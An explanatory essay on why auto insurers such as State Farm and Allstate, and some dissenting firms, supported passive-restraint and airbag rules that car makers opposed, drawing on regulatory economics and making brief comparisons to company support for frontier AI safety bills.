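# Insurers and dissenting firms that backed safety rules their industry opposed

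## Why would a company want stricter safety rules?

In November 1981 State Farm, an American car insurer, sued the US government to restore a rule that would have required new cars to protect people who had not buckled their seat belts. The government had just repealed the rule, as most car makers had asked, and the car makers' lobby joined the case on the government's side.

Companies in an industry rarely all agree on how it should be regulated. When they disagree, some of them, or firms that depend on the industry, support a rule that its main companies oppose. State Farm, for example, didn't make cars but paid insurance claims when they crashed. A dissenting firm belongs to the industry itself and backs a rule that most of its competitors, or its trade association, oppose.

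A trade association lobbies for many companies in one line of business. It testifies, comments on proposed rules and goes to court so that no single member has to. Several associations may have a stake in the same rule, though outsiders easily take one association's position for the whole industry's. In the airbag litigation, the Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association and the Automobile Importers of America opposed the National Association of Independent Insurers (*State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Department of Transportation*, D.C. Circuit, 1982).

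The fight was over Standard 208, the federal standard for protecting car occupants in crashes. Its 1967 version required only seat belts, and few people wore them. By 1981, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency in charge of the standard, estimated belt use at 11%. One remedy was a belt-use law, a state law requiring people in cars to wear their belts. The other was the passive restraint, which Justice Byron White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, defined as a device that works without any action by the occupant beyond what driving the car requires. Passive restraints include airbags, which inflate when a sensor detects a crash, and automatic belts, which stay fastened to the door and close around the occupant. The 1977 version of Standard 208 required passive restraints in all new cars by the 1984 model year and let manufacturers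 choose the device.

A similar division has appeared in artificial intelligence. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable and expensive AI models, and laws usually define them by thresholds of computing power and often revenue. Frontier bills require them to take safety measures such as publishing a safety plan, reporting serious incidents or submitting to audits. Some developers have endorsed particular bills, and people argue about their reasons much as they once argued about the insurers'.

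### Firms that gain from the safety itself

The most direct motive is that the company pays for the harm. NHTSA estimated that if Standard 208 raised belt use from 11% to 60%, it would prevent 8,750 deaths and 176,900 serious injuries a year, and would eventually save $4.3 billion a year in insurance premiums. Drivers would get that saving, and insurers would keep only what they earned between the fall in claims and the fall in premiums.

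A firm with this motive should back anything that cuts its claims, whoever bears the cost. State Farm roughly fits. According to *Safety Sells*, a history from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which auto insurers fund, State Farm had long led the insurers' campaign on bumper standards, where the money at stake was largely repair bills, and had left airbags to its competitor Allstate. A firm that expects lower claims should also be willing to lower its premiums to match, and State Farm fits this less well. It gave no discount for airbags before it had claims data, and NHTSA used this against it in court. State Farm answered that it expected losses to fall but could not say by how much.

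Makers of the safety device also stand to gain from a stricter rule, but they do not always support it. At NHTSA's hearing in August 1981, the airbag suppliers Thiokol, Talley and Romeo Kojyo avoided backing the standard and instead asked the agency to encourage airbags, possibly through a demonstration program. They probably held back because their customers, the car makers, wanted the rule gone, and because those customers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of their cars, so the standard promised few airbag orders anyway. Airbag manufacturers did support the standard through an alliance with insurers and consumer groups, where no single supplier had to oppose its buyers alone. The wording a firm asks for can reveal this motive, since an airbag seller should press for a rule that requires airbags and lose interest in one that a cheaper device satisfies.

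A company may also want a stricter rule because it already complies or nearly does, so the rule would cost it little while its competitors would have to catch up. In 1981, carmakers' positions matched their readiness fairly well. BMW planned airbags for its top three models, needed 22 months to provide them, and asked for a deadline that allowed for this. Toyota and Volkswagen could not meet the next deadline and urged repeal. But Mercedes-Benz, which had written to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader that it was ready to fit airbags across its whole range as far as production allowed, apparently chose not to testify. Being ready to comply removes a reason to oppose a rule but doesn't by itself give a company a reason to fight for it. A company that supports a rule only because it already complies can be expected to endorse requirements that match its current practice and resist stricter ones.

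### Firms that gain from what the rule does to others

The economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) is the best-known account of companies backing rules for less innocent reasons. Yandle had joined a federal price-stability council in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics, but many already knew it. He was more surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and sometimes feared that the economists would get the rules removed.

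Yandle named his explanation after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists give politicians a public reason to act, and the bootleggers represent the organized interests whose resources politicians need to win elections. Regulators also like a blanket closing rule because it is easy to administer. Yandle thought such efforts did best when the "solution" to a real public concern also moved money from one group to another.

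The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory resembles regulatory capture, in which a rule or regulator comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. It differs because the Baptists in the story could still be right about drink. The theory's weakness is that almost every rule benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for a bootlegger afterwards will find one. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called it a "perhaps novel but crude theory".

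*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a firm can profit by making its competitors' business more expensive. Predatory pricing, where a big firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up, had long been a concern in antitrust law. Raising rivals' costs is a better strategy for the big firm because it requires neither a period of losses nor large reserves. It can be profitable even if every rival survives, because rivals with higher costs cut output at once, which leaves room for a higher price. The paper notes that a mandatory product standard can exclude rivals while costing the firm that wants it almost nothing.

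Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors that take the market price as given. The strategy pays if, at the dominant firm's original output, the price rises by more than the firm's own average cost. The price rise depends on how much the rule adds to the fringe's marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit:

price rise = rise in fringe marginal cost ÷ [1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ)]

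Here ε measures how sharply buyers cut back when the price rises, εₛ measures how sharply the fringe expands, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. With invented values of 0.5 for ε, 1 for εₛ and 0.5 for σ, the divisor is 2. A rule that adds $10 to the fringe's marginal cost then raises the price by $5, and the dominant firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than $5. If all buyers would stop buying at the slightest increase, the price cannot rise and the strategy fails.

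Salop and Scheffman concluded that conduct which raises costs and prices without making buyers want the product more leaves society worse off. If demand also rises, the net effect depends on the case. Safety rules usually do raise demand, since a safer car is worth more to its buyer. A company's selfish motive for backing a rule therefore does not settle whether the rule is good.

### An invented example

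Suppose a rule requires all developers of some product, whatever their size, to each spend $10 million a year on testing and paperwork. The figures in this example are invented.

| Firm | Annual revenue | Cost if the rule covers everyone | Cost if firms under $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $5 billion | 0.2% of revenue | 0.2% |
| Middle | $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Small | $200 million | 5% | 0% |

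If the rule covers every firm, it costs the small firm 25 times as much as the large firm relative to revenue. If both earn a 10% profit margin, the rule takes 2% of the large firm's profit and half of the small firm's. This is the usual argument for suspecting big companies that ask for regulation. The R Street Institute's *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent* applies it to technology companies that call for AI rules. The economists Macedoni and Weinberger used more than 20,000 lobbying reports and reported in 2026 that larger firms were more likely to back strict rules.

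Even if the rule burdens small firms more, it still costs the large firm $10 million. A fixed cost does not change marginal cost, so the large firm benefits only if smaller competitors leave the market or never enter it. At a 10% margin, it needs $100 million in extra sales to break even, which is half of the small firm's sales. If ten small firms of that size close, it needs only a twentieth of their combined sales. The number of rivals the rule could drive out therefore matters at least as much as how unequally the burden falls.

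If the rule exempts firms with revenue under $500 million, the small firm pays nothing and gains a slight advantage over the other two. The middle firm now has the heaviest burden, followed by the large firm. A large company that backs this version can hardly be trying to drive the small one out of business, though it may welcome a barrier at the point where small firms become big enough to threaten it.

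The exemption also shifts the suspicion to competition between large firms. Suppose there is a second $5 billion company, and the first already spends the $10 million voluntarily while the second spends nothing. The rule now costs the first firm nothing new and the second $10 million. Frontier bills often have thresholds of this kind, so the comparison that matters is frequently between two large firms.

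The amendments a firm proposes to a safety rule are better evidence of whether it wants to burden its rivals than its endorsement is. A firm with this motive will oppose exemptions for small competitors, or ask for a threshold just low enough to cover the rival it worries about. It will prefer fixed costs to charges on each unit sold, which grow with its own sales, and it will want the duties to resemble its existing procedures.

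### Firms that are choosing between rules

Sometimes a company backs a rule because the alternative is several rules, or a harsher one. In *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, DeShazo and Freeman (2007) used climate policy to show how action by individual states can lead both sides of a dispute to demand federal regulation. Environmentalists want to spread the effort across the country. Industry wants preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws, so that it faces one rule instead of many different state rules. A company that wants uniformity should accept a single federal rule even if it is strict, and should lose interest if the preemption clause is removed. A company that insists on preemption but resists every substantive duty wants less regulation.

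A company that would rather have no rule at all may still endorse one because it fears a worse one. For example, many pharmaceutical companies supported the US health care law of 2010 in exchange for concessions, although Broockman (2012) notes in *The "Problem of Preferences"* that many of them seem not to have favored its passage even with those concessions. Such support should appear when a tougher bill looks likely to pass and fade when that bill dies.

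Executives may also support a rule because they think it is right. The clearest sign of this is support that hurts the company or outlasts any commercial reason for it. This belief is usually mixed with commercial motives. State Farm's general counsel, Don McHugh, told the chief executive, Ed Rust, that the passive restraint rule would both benefit public health and save State Farm money. Allstate had a similar financial stake, and its general counsel had spoken up for airbags for nearly a decade, but its chairman did not want to lead an attack on the Reagan administration's decision. The two insurers seem to have acted differently because of the people who led them. This account may reflect flattering memories, since IIHS, which insurers fund, drew it from interviews with the lawyers more than ten years later.

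### Sincere and strategic support

A company's support for a safety rule is strategic if the company would prefer no rule but backs this one to shape it or to avoid a worse one. Support is sincere if the company would choose the rule over no rule, even for selfish reasons. For example, an insurer may want fewer claims, or a company may want to burden its rivals.

*Business Power and Social Policy* (Hacker and Pierson, 2002) explains why it is easy to confuse a company that wants a strict rule with one that is settling for it. Suppose a company prefers no rule, while safety advocates prefer the strictest one possible. Events then shift the debate until the legislature is choosing only between a strict rule and a very strict one. The company endorses the strict rule, and it passes. An observer who sees only that last vote will conclude that business wanted the rule and got its way, when the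 company had lost its preferred option before the vote began.

Medicare, the US health insurance program for the elderly, shows how convincing a false signal of business support can be. In 1960 the American Medical Association and business groups promoted a modest aid program for the poor, hoping to head off something larger. In February 1965, when a Democratic landslide had left Medicare close to certain, a representative of the National Association of Manufacturers wrote that industry could strongly support a major provision of the bill. Broockman found that the association had not truly favored the program. The letter was addressed to a congressman with a hand in the bill, but it looks candid because it sat in an archive and not in a press release.

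A company that likes a bill may also hide its support to win further concessions, as a car buyer hides enthusiasm from a salesman.

The political scientist Peter Swenson argues that business support for the welfare state reflected a sincere wish to even out costs, since large firms gained when the state took over benefits that their smaller competitors did not provide. He points to employers who favored new programs in private communications and meetings as well as in public. Hacker and Pierson regard such support as mostly reluctant acquiescence. Both sides can quote the same endorsements, so an endorsement alone cannot show which interpretation is right. Broockman proposes following what a group says over time and to different audiences, and checking whether its position changes when the political odds do.

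State Farm's lawsuit is hard to explain as strategic support. When the company filed, the rule was already gone, the administration was hostile to it, and no harsher rule was coming that a milder one might have prevented. It is harder to say whether State Farm sued more to save lives or to save money, because the rule served both aims.

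## Why did auto insurers come to support safer car design?

Auto insurers paid for crashes for decades before any of them campaigned for safer cars. Until the mid-1960s, most people who worked on road safety in the United States believed that drivers caused accidents and that manufacturers already made cars as safe as they could. Traffic police, driving teachers and the National Safety Council therefore asked for better roads, stricter enforcement and more careful drivers. Insurers did little to dispute this view, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) describes them as traditionally reluctant to challenge car makers. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), Ralph Nader counted auto insurers among the defenders of the status quo.

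Insurers had always had to pay claims, and one had even tried to reduce the cost, so that cost alone can't explain why they later turned against the car makers.

### Liberty Mutual's survival cars

In 1951 the insurer Liberty Mutual and Cornell University began to study what injures people in crashes, using accident reports and medical records from around the country. *1957 Cornell-Liberty Safety Car* (2016), by a curator at The Henry Ford, the museum that now owns one of the resulting cars, lists the main findings. Doors burst open too easily, and a person thrown out of the car was more than twice as likely to suffer a serious injury. The head was the most commonly injured part of the body. Crashes often pushed the steering wheel into the driver's chest, though many people believed the wheel protected the driver.

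Frank Crandell, Liberty Mutual's chief engineer, used this research to build two prototypes, Survival Cars I and II, from ordinary production cars. He wanted the occupants to survive a crash at 40 to 50 miles per hour. The first car, a modified 1956 Ford Fairlane, had more than 60 protective features, including seat belts, head restraints, a padded dashboard and doors that latched in three places. The driver sat in the middle and steered with two handles instead of a wheel. In The Henry Ford's *Cutaway View of the Liberty Mutual Survival Car I, circa 1956*, Liberty Mutual's label describes an "interior cabin" meant to insulate the occupants from the collision outside.

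Liberty Mutual never planned to sell the car but hoped that manufacturers would copy its ideas. They ignored or mocked the prototypes, according to IIHS, and after the project ended in 1961 insurers left car design alone for about a decade. Liberty Mutual had no way to pressure manufacturers. It could not reward drivers for choosing a car that nobody sold, and no federal agency could set safety standards for all new cars until Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966.

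### William Haddon and the second collision

The insurers' later case for safer cars came from William Haddon, a public health doctor who began studying car injuries at the New York State Health Department in the late 1950s. The psychologist James Gibson had proposed that only an exchange of energy can injure a living body. In a car crash, that energy is mostly mechanical. Hugh DeHaven, an earlier researcher who had survived a plane crash in the First World War, had concluded that a body can briefly withstand 200 times the force of gravity if the force acts across its length. Haddon reasoned that injuries depend heavily on how a car spreads the force, which engineers can change. He disliked the word "accident" because it suggested a random event that nobody could control.

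Haddon and his collaborator James Goddard split a crash into a first collision, when the car hits something, and a second, when the person inside hits the car. They accepted that the vehicle may do little to cause the first collision, but argued that the second causes the injuries. Preventing those injuries therefore doesn't require knowing why the first collision happened, because drunk and careful drivers hit the same dashboard.

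They also argued that passive protection is better than active protection, such as seat belts, which have to be fastened on every trip. Public health agencies had found that measures work best when they don't need people's continued cooperation. Speaking to the Senate in 1967, Haddon gave the examples of pasteurized milk and chlorinated water, which protect people who never think about them.

This argument was strong because few people wore seat belts. In 1983 the Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, estimated that manual belts cut their wearers' risk of death by about 50%, but that only a little over 12% of people wore them. If wearers and non-wearers crash equally often, belts prevent about 6% of deaths at that rate of use (0.50 × 0.12). The department estimated that airbags would cut deaths by 20% to 44%, with lap belts worn at the usual low rate. IIHS reports that, by the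 department's estimate, belt use would have to reach 40% to match the lower figure and 87% to match the higher one.

The same calculation also supports the car makers' best reply, that if a law could get most people to buckle up, seat belts might do as well as passive protection and were cheaper. The Australian state of Victoria had required belts since the early 1970s, and observers there found 75% of people in metropolitan areas wearing them. Haddon's case for passive protection was strongest where nobody expected such a law to pass, and few people expected one in the United States in the 1970s.

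Haddon held these views long before insurers paid him. In 1966 President Johnson chose him as the first head of the agency that became NHTSA. At a meeting with car makers and an airbag supplier in July 1968, he ranked passive protection as the top priority once some basic work on car bodies and windshields was finished. He also warned against forcing airbags on the public before anyone had fully evaluated them. John Volpe, President Nixon's transportation secretary, asked Haddon to resign in February 1969, and Haddon almost immediately became president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (the Institute).

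### How one insurer's position became the industry's

When NHTSA proposed its first passive restraint rule in May 1970, Allstate was the only auto insurer to send a comment. NHTSA had proposed covering every seat in 1973, but Allstate wanted airbags that year only for the right front passenger, with the other seats following a year later. Haddon filed no comment on the Institute's behalf, although the Institute had invited Volpe and the new head of NHTSA to speak at its symposium that June.

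Allstate became much bolder over the next three years. It bought airbag-equipped cars from Ford and General Motors (GM) for its own fleet, added seat belts to the GM cars that came without them, and praised airbags in magazines and on television. Its knowledge of claims also helped it see things that the car makers' engineers could miss. In 1973 GM published a study in which four of its engineers reviewed 706 fatal crashes. They judged that airbags alone would have saved 18% of the victims, and lap and shoulder belts, if worn, 31%. John Trees, an Allstate actuary, told the Senate that the sample was biased. About half the cases came from an insurer that GM owned, which covered damage to vehicles but not liability. Its files would therefore contain too many single-car crashes, which are more severe than average.

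In March 1974 NHTSA proposed a new version of the rule, and this time insurers with the overwhelming majority of the industry's business joined Allstate in supporting it. IIHS attributes the change to pressure on premiums. Repair and medical costs were rising fast, and states had tightened their control of insurance rates. The oil embargo of late 1973 then reduced driving and traffic deaths, and state regulators argued that insurers were getting a windfall and should charge less. In January 1974 the federal government froze auto premiums until mid-March.

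An insurer can normally recover the cost of higher claims eventually by raising premiums. When regulators hold premiums down, it has to reduce the claims instead. Haddon and Donald Schaffer, Allstate's general counsel, persuaded the other insurers that a passive restraint rule was one way to do that.

This account depends on the memory of Martin Albaum, who wrote the Institute's history. He sat on its board for eighteen years and was an officer of an insurer that campaigned for airbags, so he might have preferred a nobler explanation than a financial one. His choice of the financial one makes it more believable. Haddon still played an important part. Insurers that needed fewer claims could have asked for more traffic police or lower speed limits, as they might have in the 1950s. They asked for airbags because Haddon and Schaffer had convinced them that airbags would work.

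### How the Institute worked

Insurance associations had founded the Institute in 1959, and the industry hired Haddon to turn it into an active research and publicity organization. Insurers funded it and their executives sat on its board, so car makers had reason to distrust its conclusions. The Institute's best defense was to collect evidence that others could check.

Much of the Institute's early research consisted of watching drivers. People exaggerate when an interviewer asks whether they wear a seat belt, so the Institute sent observers to look into cars. They found lap belts on 16% of drivers in large metropolitan areas and 9% in small cities. When car makers paid for a belt campaign in Grand Rapids, Michigan, in 1977, the share of drivers who told telephone interviewers they usually wore belts rose from 29% to 41%. But the Institute's observers saw belts on 13% of drivers there and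 on 12% in Milwaukee, which had had no campaign. In an earlier experiment, half of 13,000 cable television subscribers in one city saw belt advertisements in prime time, and their belt use did not differ significantly from that of the other half, who saw none.

These results weakened the car makers' case for education instead of airbags, and they weakened the insurers' old position just as much.

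The Institute also filmed crash tests. At a federal hearing in 1975, it showed footage of cars hitting a barrier at over 35 miles per hour, some with airbags and some without, so that officials could see the dummies without airbags strike the dashboard. It reported each development in the rulemaking in its newsletter, *Status Report*, and its staff testified at many hearings. An affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, used claims records from multiple insurers to compare injuries in different cars, since a single insurer might have too few claims on one model to learn much from them.

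The Institute sometimes published results that did not help its funders. It sponsored a study of North Carolina crashes which found that lap belts, when worn, cut serious and fatal injuries by 43%, a figure that people who preferred belts to airbags could cite. In 1977 its data affiliate reported that Volkswagen Rabbits with automatic belts had 24% fewer no-fault injury claims than Rabbits with ordinary belts. Two years later the affiliate published a new comparison that showed almost no difference.

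The Institute's record on airbags and children is worse. GM's research had suggested that an inflating airbag could injure a child standing or leaning too close. In 1975 the Institute surveyed 4,602 children in cars leaving shopping malls and found only 123 in positions where an airbag would hit them early. It used this finding to play down the danger, but 123 was nearly 3% of the children surveyed, and the country had tens of millions of cars. Passenger airbags did later harm children and small adults. According to IIHS, insurers and car makers then worked together to promote back seats for children and gentler airbags.

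Government officials also questioned the Institute's research. When Transportation Secretary Brock Adams required passive restraints in 1977, he rejected GM's estimate of airbag effectiveness because it relied on the judgments of GM employees. He set aside the Institute's more favorable study as too narrow.

### What insurers stood to gain

Critics of the insurers thought their motive was obviously financial. According to a commentary from the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market group, insurers promised fewer deaths and injuries, but airbags would also save the companies millions of dollars in claims. It is less clear how much of that money the insurers would have kept.

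In 1977, the expected savings from front airbags looked large enough to cover their cost. The Department of Transportation put that cost at $112 a car. The insurer Nationwide expected savings of $32.50 a car, evidently each year, if every car had them. On those figures, an airbag would pay for itself in about three and a half years, before discounting.

By 1983 the department had raised its estimate of the cost to $320 and lowered its estimate of how well airbags worked. It also calculated how much each device would save in insurance over a car's ten-year life, discounted because money saved later is worth less than money saved now. The last column of this table divides those savings by the added cost.

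| Device | Added cost per car | Assumption | Insurance savings | Share of cost covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front airbags | $320 | 20% effective | $72 | 23% |
| Front airbags | $320 | 40% effective | $215 | 67% |
| Simple automatic belts | $80 | 20% of people use them | $20 | 25% |
| Simple automatic belts | $80 | 80% of people use them | $197 | 246% |

Lower insurance premiums would not cover the cost of airbags on either assumption. The buyer of a new car would pay $320 for them and save at most $215 in premiums, leaving a net cost of between $105 and $248. Many people would think that a fair price for a lower chance of dying, but the case for airbags depended on the lives saved rather than the insurance savings.

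An insurer doesn't buy the device, so it cares about the table's savings column, where airbags beat automatic belts whether the assumptions are good or bad. For a driver, an $80 belt that most people used would have been a far better bargain than a $320 airbag, with nearly the same effect on claims. Insurers therefore preferred airbags partly because someone else would pay for them. They also had a respectable reason, since owners could detach many automatic belts and the savings would vanish if they did.

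Insurers would have kept the savings only until competition and state regulators brought premiums down. If the $215 in savings were spread evenly over ten years and premiums took two years to reflect it, insurers would keep about $43 and their customers would get the other $172. The two-year delay is invented, but customers would get most of the money with any delay much shorter than the life of a car.

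After premiums have adjusted, fewer claims could even reduce insurers' profits, because they would be selling a cheaper product. If the industry earned 3 cents on each premium dollar, again an invented figure, the $4.3 billion cut that NHTSA once expected would lower its profit by $129 million a year. So in ordinary times the financial motive is weaker than the critics assumed, but it is much stronger when regulators won't let premiums rise with costs, as in early 1974.

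Insurers also have a reason to want a rule for all cars instead of just rewarding customers who buy airbags. In many states, the at-fault driver's insurer pays for people injured in the other car, so an airbag in a car covered by one insurer may save money for another. No insurer gets the full benefit of its own customers' airbags, but every insurer gains if all cars have them. Don Segraves, who spoke for the insurance trade associations in 1975, made a similar distinction. He promised immediate discounts of 15% to 20% on medical-payment and no-fault coverage, which pay for the policyholder's own injuries, and expected further savings in liability and life insurance.

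Bruce Yandle and Robert Kneuper examined this case in *Auto Insurers and the Air Bag* (1994). In Yandle's bootleggers-and-Baptists theory, insurers would be the bootleggers, and doctors and consumer groups the Baptists. Insurers fit that role only loosely, because an airbag rule did not close any competing insurer or raise one insurer's costs more than another's. Car buyers paid the makers of airbags, and some of that money came back to drivers as lower premiums.

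### The dispute over discounts

Allstate wrote to the transportation secretary in September 1973 that it would take 30% off its no-fault and medical-payment premiums for cars with airbags. Nationwide had announced a similar discount by 1975.

These promises cost insurers little at first. When Allstate made its offer, Ford had built 831 cars with passenger airbags and GM about 1,000 with its own system, and some of these cars belonged to Allstate. GM sold only about 10,000 more between 1974 and 1976. A $20 annual discount for each of those owners would have cost all the country's insurers together about $200,000 a year. The discount would become expensive only if the rule passed and airbags did not work.

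Allstate took a larger risk when it offered to sell GM product liability insurance, which pays when a defective product hurts someone. It would charge no more for cars with airbags than for cars without them. GM and Ford had both cited lawsuits over faulty airbags as a reason for caution, and Allstate was offering to cover the cost of such suits. The offer is better evidence than the discounts that Allstate believed what it said.

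In 1983, State Farm was still refusing to give a discount without claims data. At a hearing that December, Barry Felrice, NHTSA's associate administrator for rulemaking, asked why the agency should base a national rule on data that State Farm considered too limited to justify a discount. State Farm replied that other insurers were giving discounts, which did not really answer his question.

State Farm had given a better answer earlier in court, that it could not say how far its losses would fall. To set a price, an insurer has to know roughly how large the savings will be, while a regulator only has to know that the benefits exceed the costs. The department's estimates of the insurance savings ranged from $72 to $215, so the uncertainty was real. But State Farm could still have offered a discount based on the low figure, about $7 a year per car, and so few cars had airbags that the company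 would hardly have noticed the cost. Its refusal seems to reflect attachment to a general pricing policy more than doubt about airbags, but it gave opponents an easy argument.

Ralph Nader thought insurance discounts had no bearing on a safety rule, but New York legislators passed a law requiring insurers to take at least $50 a year off the premium for a car with airbags.

### William Nordhaus's estimates

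Insurers officially doubted that cost-benefit analysis should decide the question. The Institute's Brian O'Neill had told NHTSA in 1975 that nobody could reliably price many of the costs of a death, and that the agency should instead compare how well each restraint prevented injuries. But presidents Ford and Carter both wanted officials to weigh the cost of new rules, and car makers' consultants found belts far cheaper. So insurers supported a series of studies by the Yale economist William Nordhaus.

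In his December 1983 update, Nordhaus estimated that Standard 208 would bring $2.7 billion to $4 billion a year in benefits. He assumed that most manufacturers would use automatic belts, and he expected larger benefits if they all used airbags. He calculated that the standard would still be worthwhile if it raised belt use by only 8 percentage points and airbags cost $825 a car, more than twice the government's estimate. He compared the standard's effect to eliminating deaths from tuberculosis.

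The most uncertain part of any such estimate was how many people would leave their automatic belts fastened. Nordhaus avoided guessing by using records of deaths in Volkswagen Rabbits, some of which had automatic belts. NHTSA had found 0.78 front-seat deaths in Rabbits with automatic belts for every 2.34 in the others, and later estimated the reduction at about half.

Real deaths are better evidence than a guess about behavior, but Rabbit owners may not have been typical. In one survey, 84% of Rabbit owners with automatic belts said they would want them again, compared with 41% of owners who had them in GM's Chevette and found them less comfortable. People who choose a car with unusual belts may also drive more carefully than others. A rule would have put automatic belts in the cars of drivers who disliked them, and many of those drivers could have disconnected the belts. But Nordhaus's test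 required only 8 extra percentage points, so the standard could pass even if most drivers behaved much worse than Rabbit owners.

Nordhaus also answered a University of Michigan study by Barbara Richardson, who had predicted that a passive restraint rule would eliminate between 60,000 and 200,000 jobs. He objected that she had assumed every car would get an airbag, the most expensive choice, and that buyers would place no value on it. He estimated that car makers would lose few jobs, if any, and that makers of belts and airbags would add more jobs than car makers lost. His second objection is strong, because people who value an airbag will cut back less on buying cars than people who regard it as a tax. But it is harder to prove, because GM had sold very few airbags when it offered them as an option, though dealers had done little to promote them.

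### Did airbags reduce claims at all?

All these calculations assume that people with airbags drive the way they did before. Some economists doubted this, because a driver who has a device that makes crashes less dangerous may go faster or follow more closely, which cancels some of the safety gain. Economists call this offsetting behavior.

Peterson, Hoffer and Millner (1995), in *Are Drivers of Air-Bag-Equipped Cars More Aggressive?*, tested the idea after airbags had become common. *Reason*'s *Nanny State* (1996) reports that they compared insurance claims for cars from the 1989 to 1993 model years and found more injury and collision claims for the models with airbags. Steven Peterson's explanation was that an airbag let him drive more aggressively without facing more risk. *Reason* concluded that this behavior canceled the benefit for drivers and put other people in greater danger.

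The claims figures do not show that airbags changed how people drove. People who expected to crash, or who drove more, may have been keener to buy cars with airbags, in which case they would have filed more claims anyway. An airbag can also lead to a claim without any change in driving, because it may bruise or scrape the person it saves and has to be replaced after it inflates. Only comparing the same drivers before and after they got airbags, or very similar drivers with and without them, could separate these explanations.

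Claims are also a poor measure of deaths, because most injury claims are for minor injuries. Reason itself cites an Institute study that found airbags reduced deaths in frontal crashes by 24% beyond what seat belts achieved. Both results could be right, because a driver who survives a serious crash with a sprained wrist and a bill for a new airbag still adds to the number of claims. If that happened often, the insurers were right that airbags would save lives but overestimated how much money they would save.

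## How did insurers overturn the repeal of the airbag rule?

The rule State Farm sued to save had already changed many times. White counted about 60 official notices on Standard 208, in which the government imposed passive restraints, amended the requirement, withdrew it, brought it back and withdrew it again. The table lists the main versions before the repeal.

| Issued | What it required | What became of it |
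|---|---|---|
| November 1970 | Passive restraints in front seats by July 1973 | NHTSA replaced it four months later |
| March 1971 | Front seats by August 1973, all seats by August 1975 | NHTSA delayed it after President Nixon intervened |
| February 1972 | Front seats by August 1975, with an ignition interlock allowed until then | A court rejected its test dummy, and Congress banned the interlock |
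| December 1976 | Nothing new, but a trial of up to 500,000 cars | The next transportation secretary dropped it |
| June 1977 | Large cars from the 1982 model year, all cars by 1984 | NHTSA delayed it in April 1981 and repealed it in October |

### From the first proposal to the 1977 rule

In June 1969 the Department of Transportation announced that it was considering a standard for "inflatable occupant restraint systems", to take effect by January 1972. The law required NHTSA to specify how well a car must protect people and to leave the choice of device to manufacturers, so later versions of the standard mentioned only passive restraints. The change made little difference at first because only an airbag could meet the standard.

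Car makers fought the rule in public and in private. On April 27, 1971, Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of the Ford Motor Company met Nixon in the Oval Office, where a hidden system taped the conversation. Iacocca complained about the cost of safety rules, especially airbags, and Nixon said he would see what he could do. John Ehrlichman, Nixon's domestic affairs adviser, testified in 1994 that the president later told him to have Transportation Secretary John Volpe stop the airbag rule. Volpe protested and took his case to Nixon, who refused to change his mind. A White House memo from August 1971, which IIHS cites from the National Archives, supports most of Ehrlichman's account.

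Volpe's department then negotiated a weaker rule with the car makers. The new rule delayed passive restraints by two years and in the meantime let manufacturers use an ignition interlock, which keeps the engine from starting until the people in front fasten their belts. The presidential assistant Peter Flanigan told Nixon that the companies would publicly ask for a later date but had assured him they found the rule entirely acceptable.

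Most car makers were already challenging the standard in court. In December 1972 a federal appeals court upheld NHTSA's power to require technology still in development. But it found that the agency's crash-test dummy gave results too inconsistent for a legal standard, and NHTSA had to specify a new dummy before it could enforce the rule.

The interlock arrived in 1974 models and raised belt use, as NHTSA had hoped. When the Institute observed city drivers, 44% of those with the interlock wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 8% of those with only a buzzer and a light. But drivers hated the interlock, and mechanics helped them disable it. The House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 to ban it, and the law Congress passed in October 1974 also let Congress veto any future rule that required something other than seat belts.

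The ban also created a loophole. NHTSA had originally required automatic belts to stay attached to the car. In April 1974, at a manufacturer's suggestion, it accepted belts with an ordinary buckle, as long as an interlock and a buzzer pushed people to refasten them. When Congress banned those devices, NHTSA dropped the condition but still accepted the buckle. A car maker could now satisfy a passive restraint rule with a belt that the owner could undo once and never use again.

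Allstate kept campaigning for airbags throughout these years. While Congress debated the interlock, it ran newspaper ads about James Jonas, a doctor who had survived a high-speed collision in an airbag-equipped Buick with only a sprained wrist. For the 1975 hearings, it hired John DeLorean, a former senior GM executive, to supervise a cost-benefit study. Allstate's general counsel, Donald Schaffer, accused car makers of resisting airbags for reasons unrelated to whether they worked.

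Schaffer also represented Allstate when William Coleman, President Ford's transportation secretary, tried to settle the dispute by agreement. Coleman believed passive restraints would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In December 1976 he still declined to require them, because he expected the public to reject them as it had rejected the interlock, and wanted people to see airbags working first. On January 18, 1977, two days before the administration left office, he announced a set of contracts. Ford would build 140,000 cars with driver airbags, GM would prepare to build 300,000 airbag cars, and Allstate and two other insurers promised discounts. But the car makers had insisted on a clause that would release them if the department proposed another passive restraint rule.

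Coleman's successor, Brock Adams, proposed an airbag rule within two months, which ended the trial before anyone had built a car for it. Adams issued the final rule that June, arguing that Americans would soon be driving smaller cars and would need more protection in them. Congress did not use its veto, and in 1979 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the rule. But its first deadline was September 1981, after a new president had taken office.

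### The repeal

Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981 promising to cut regulation, while American car makers were losing sales and laying off workers. In February the Department of Transportation proposed giving manufacturers of large cars another year to comply with the airbag rule. It conceded that the delay would lead to 600 more deaths and 4,300 more serious injuries.

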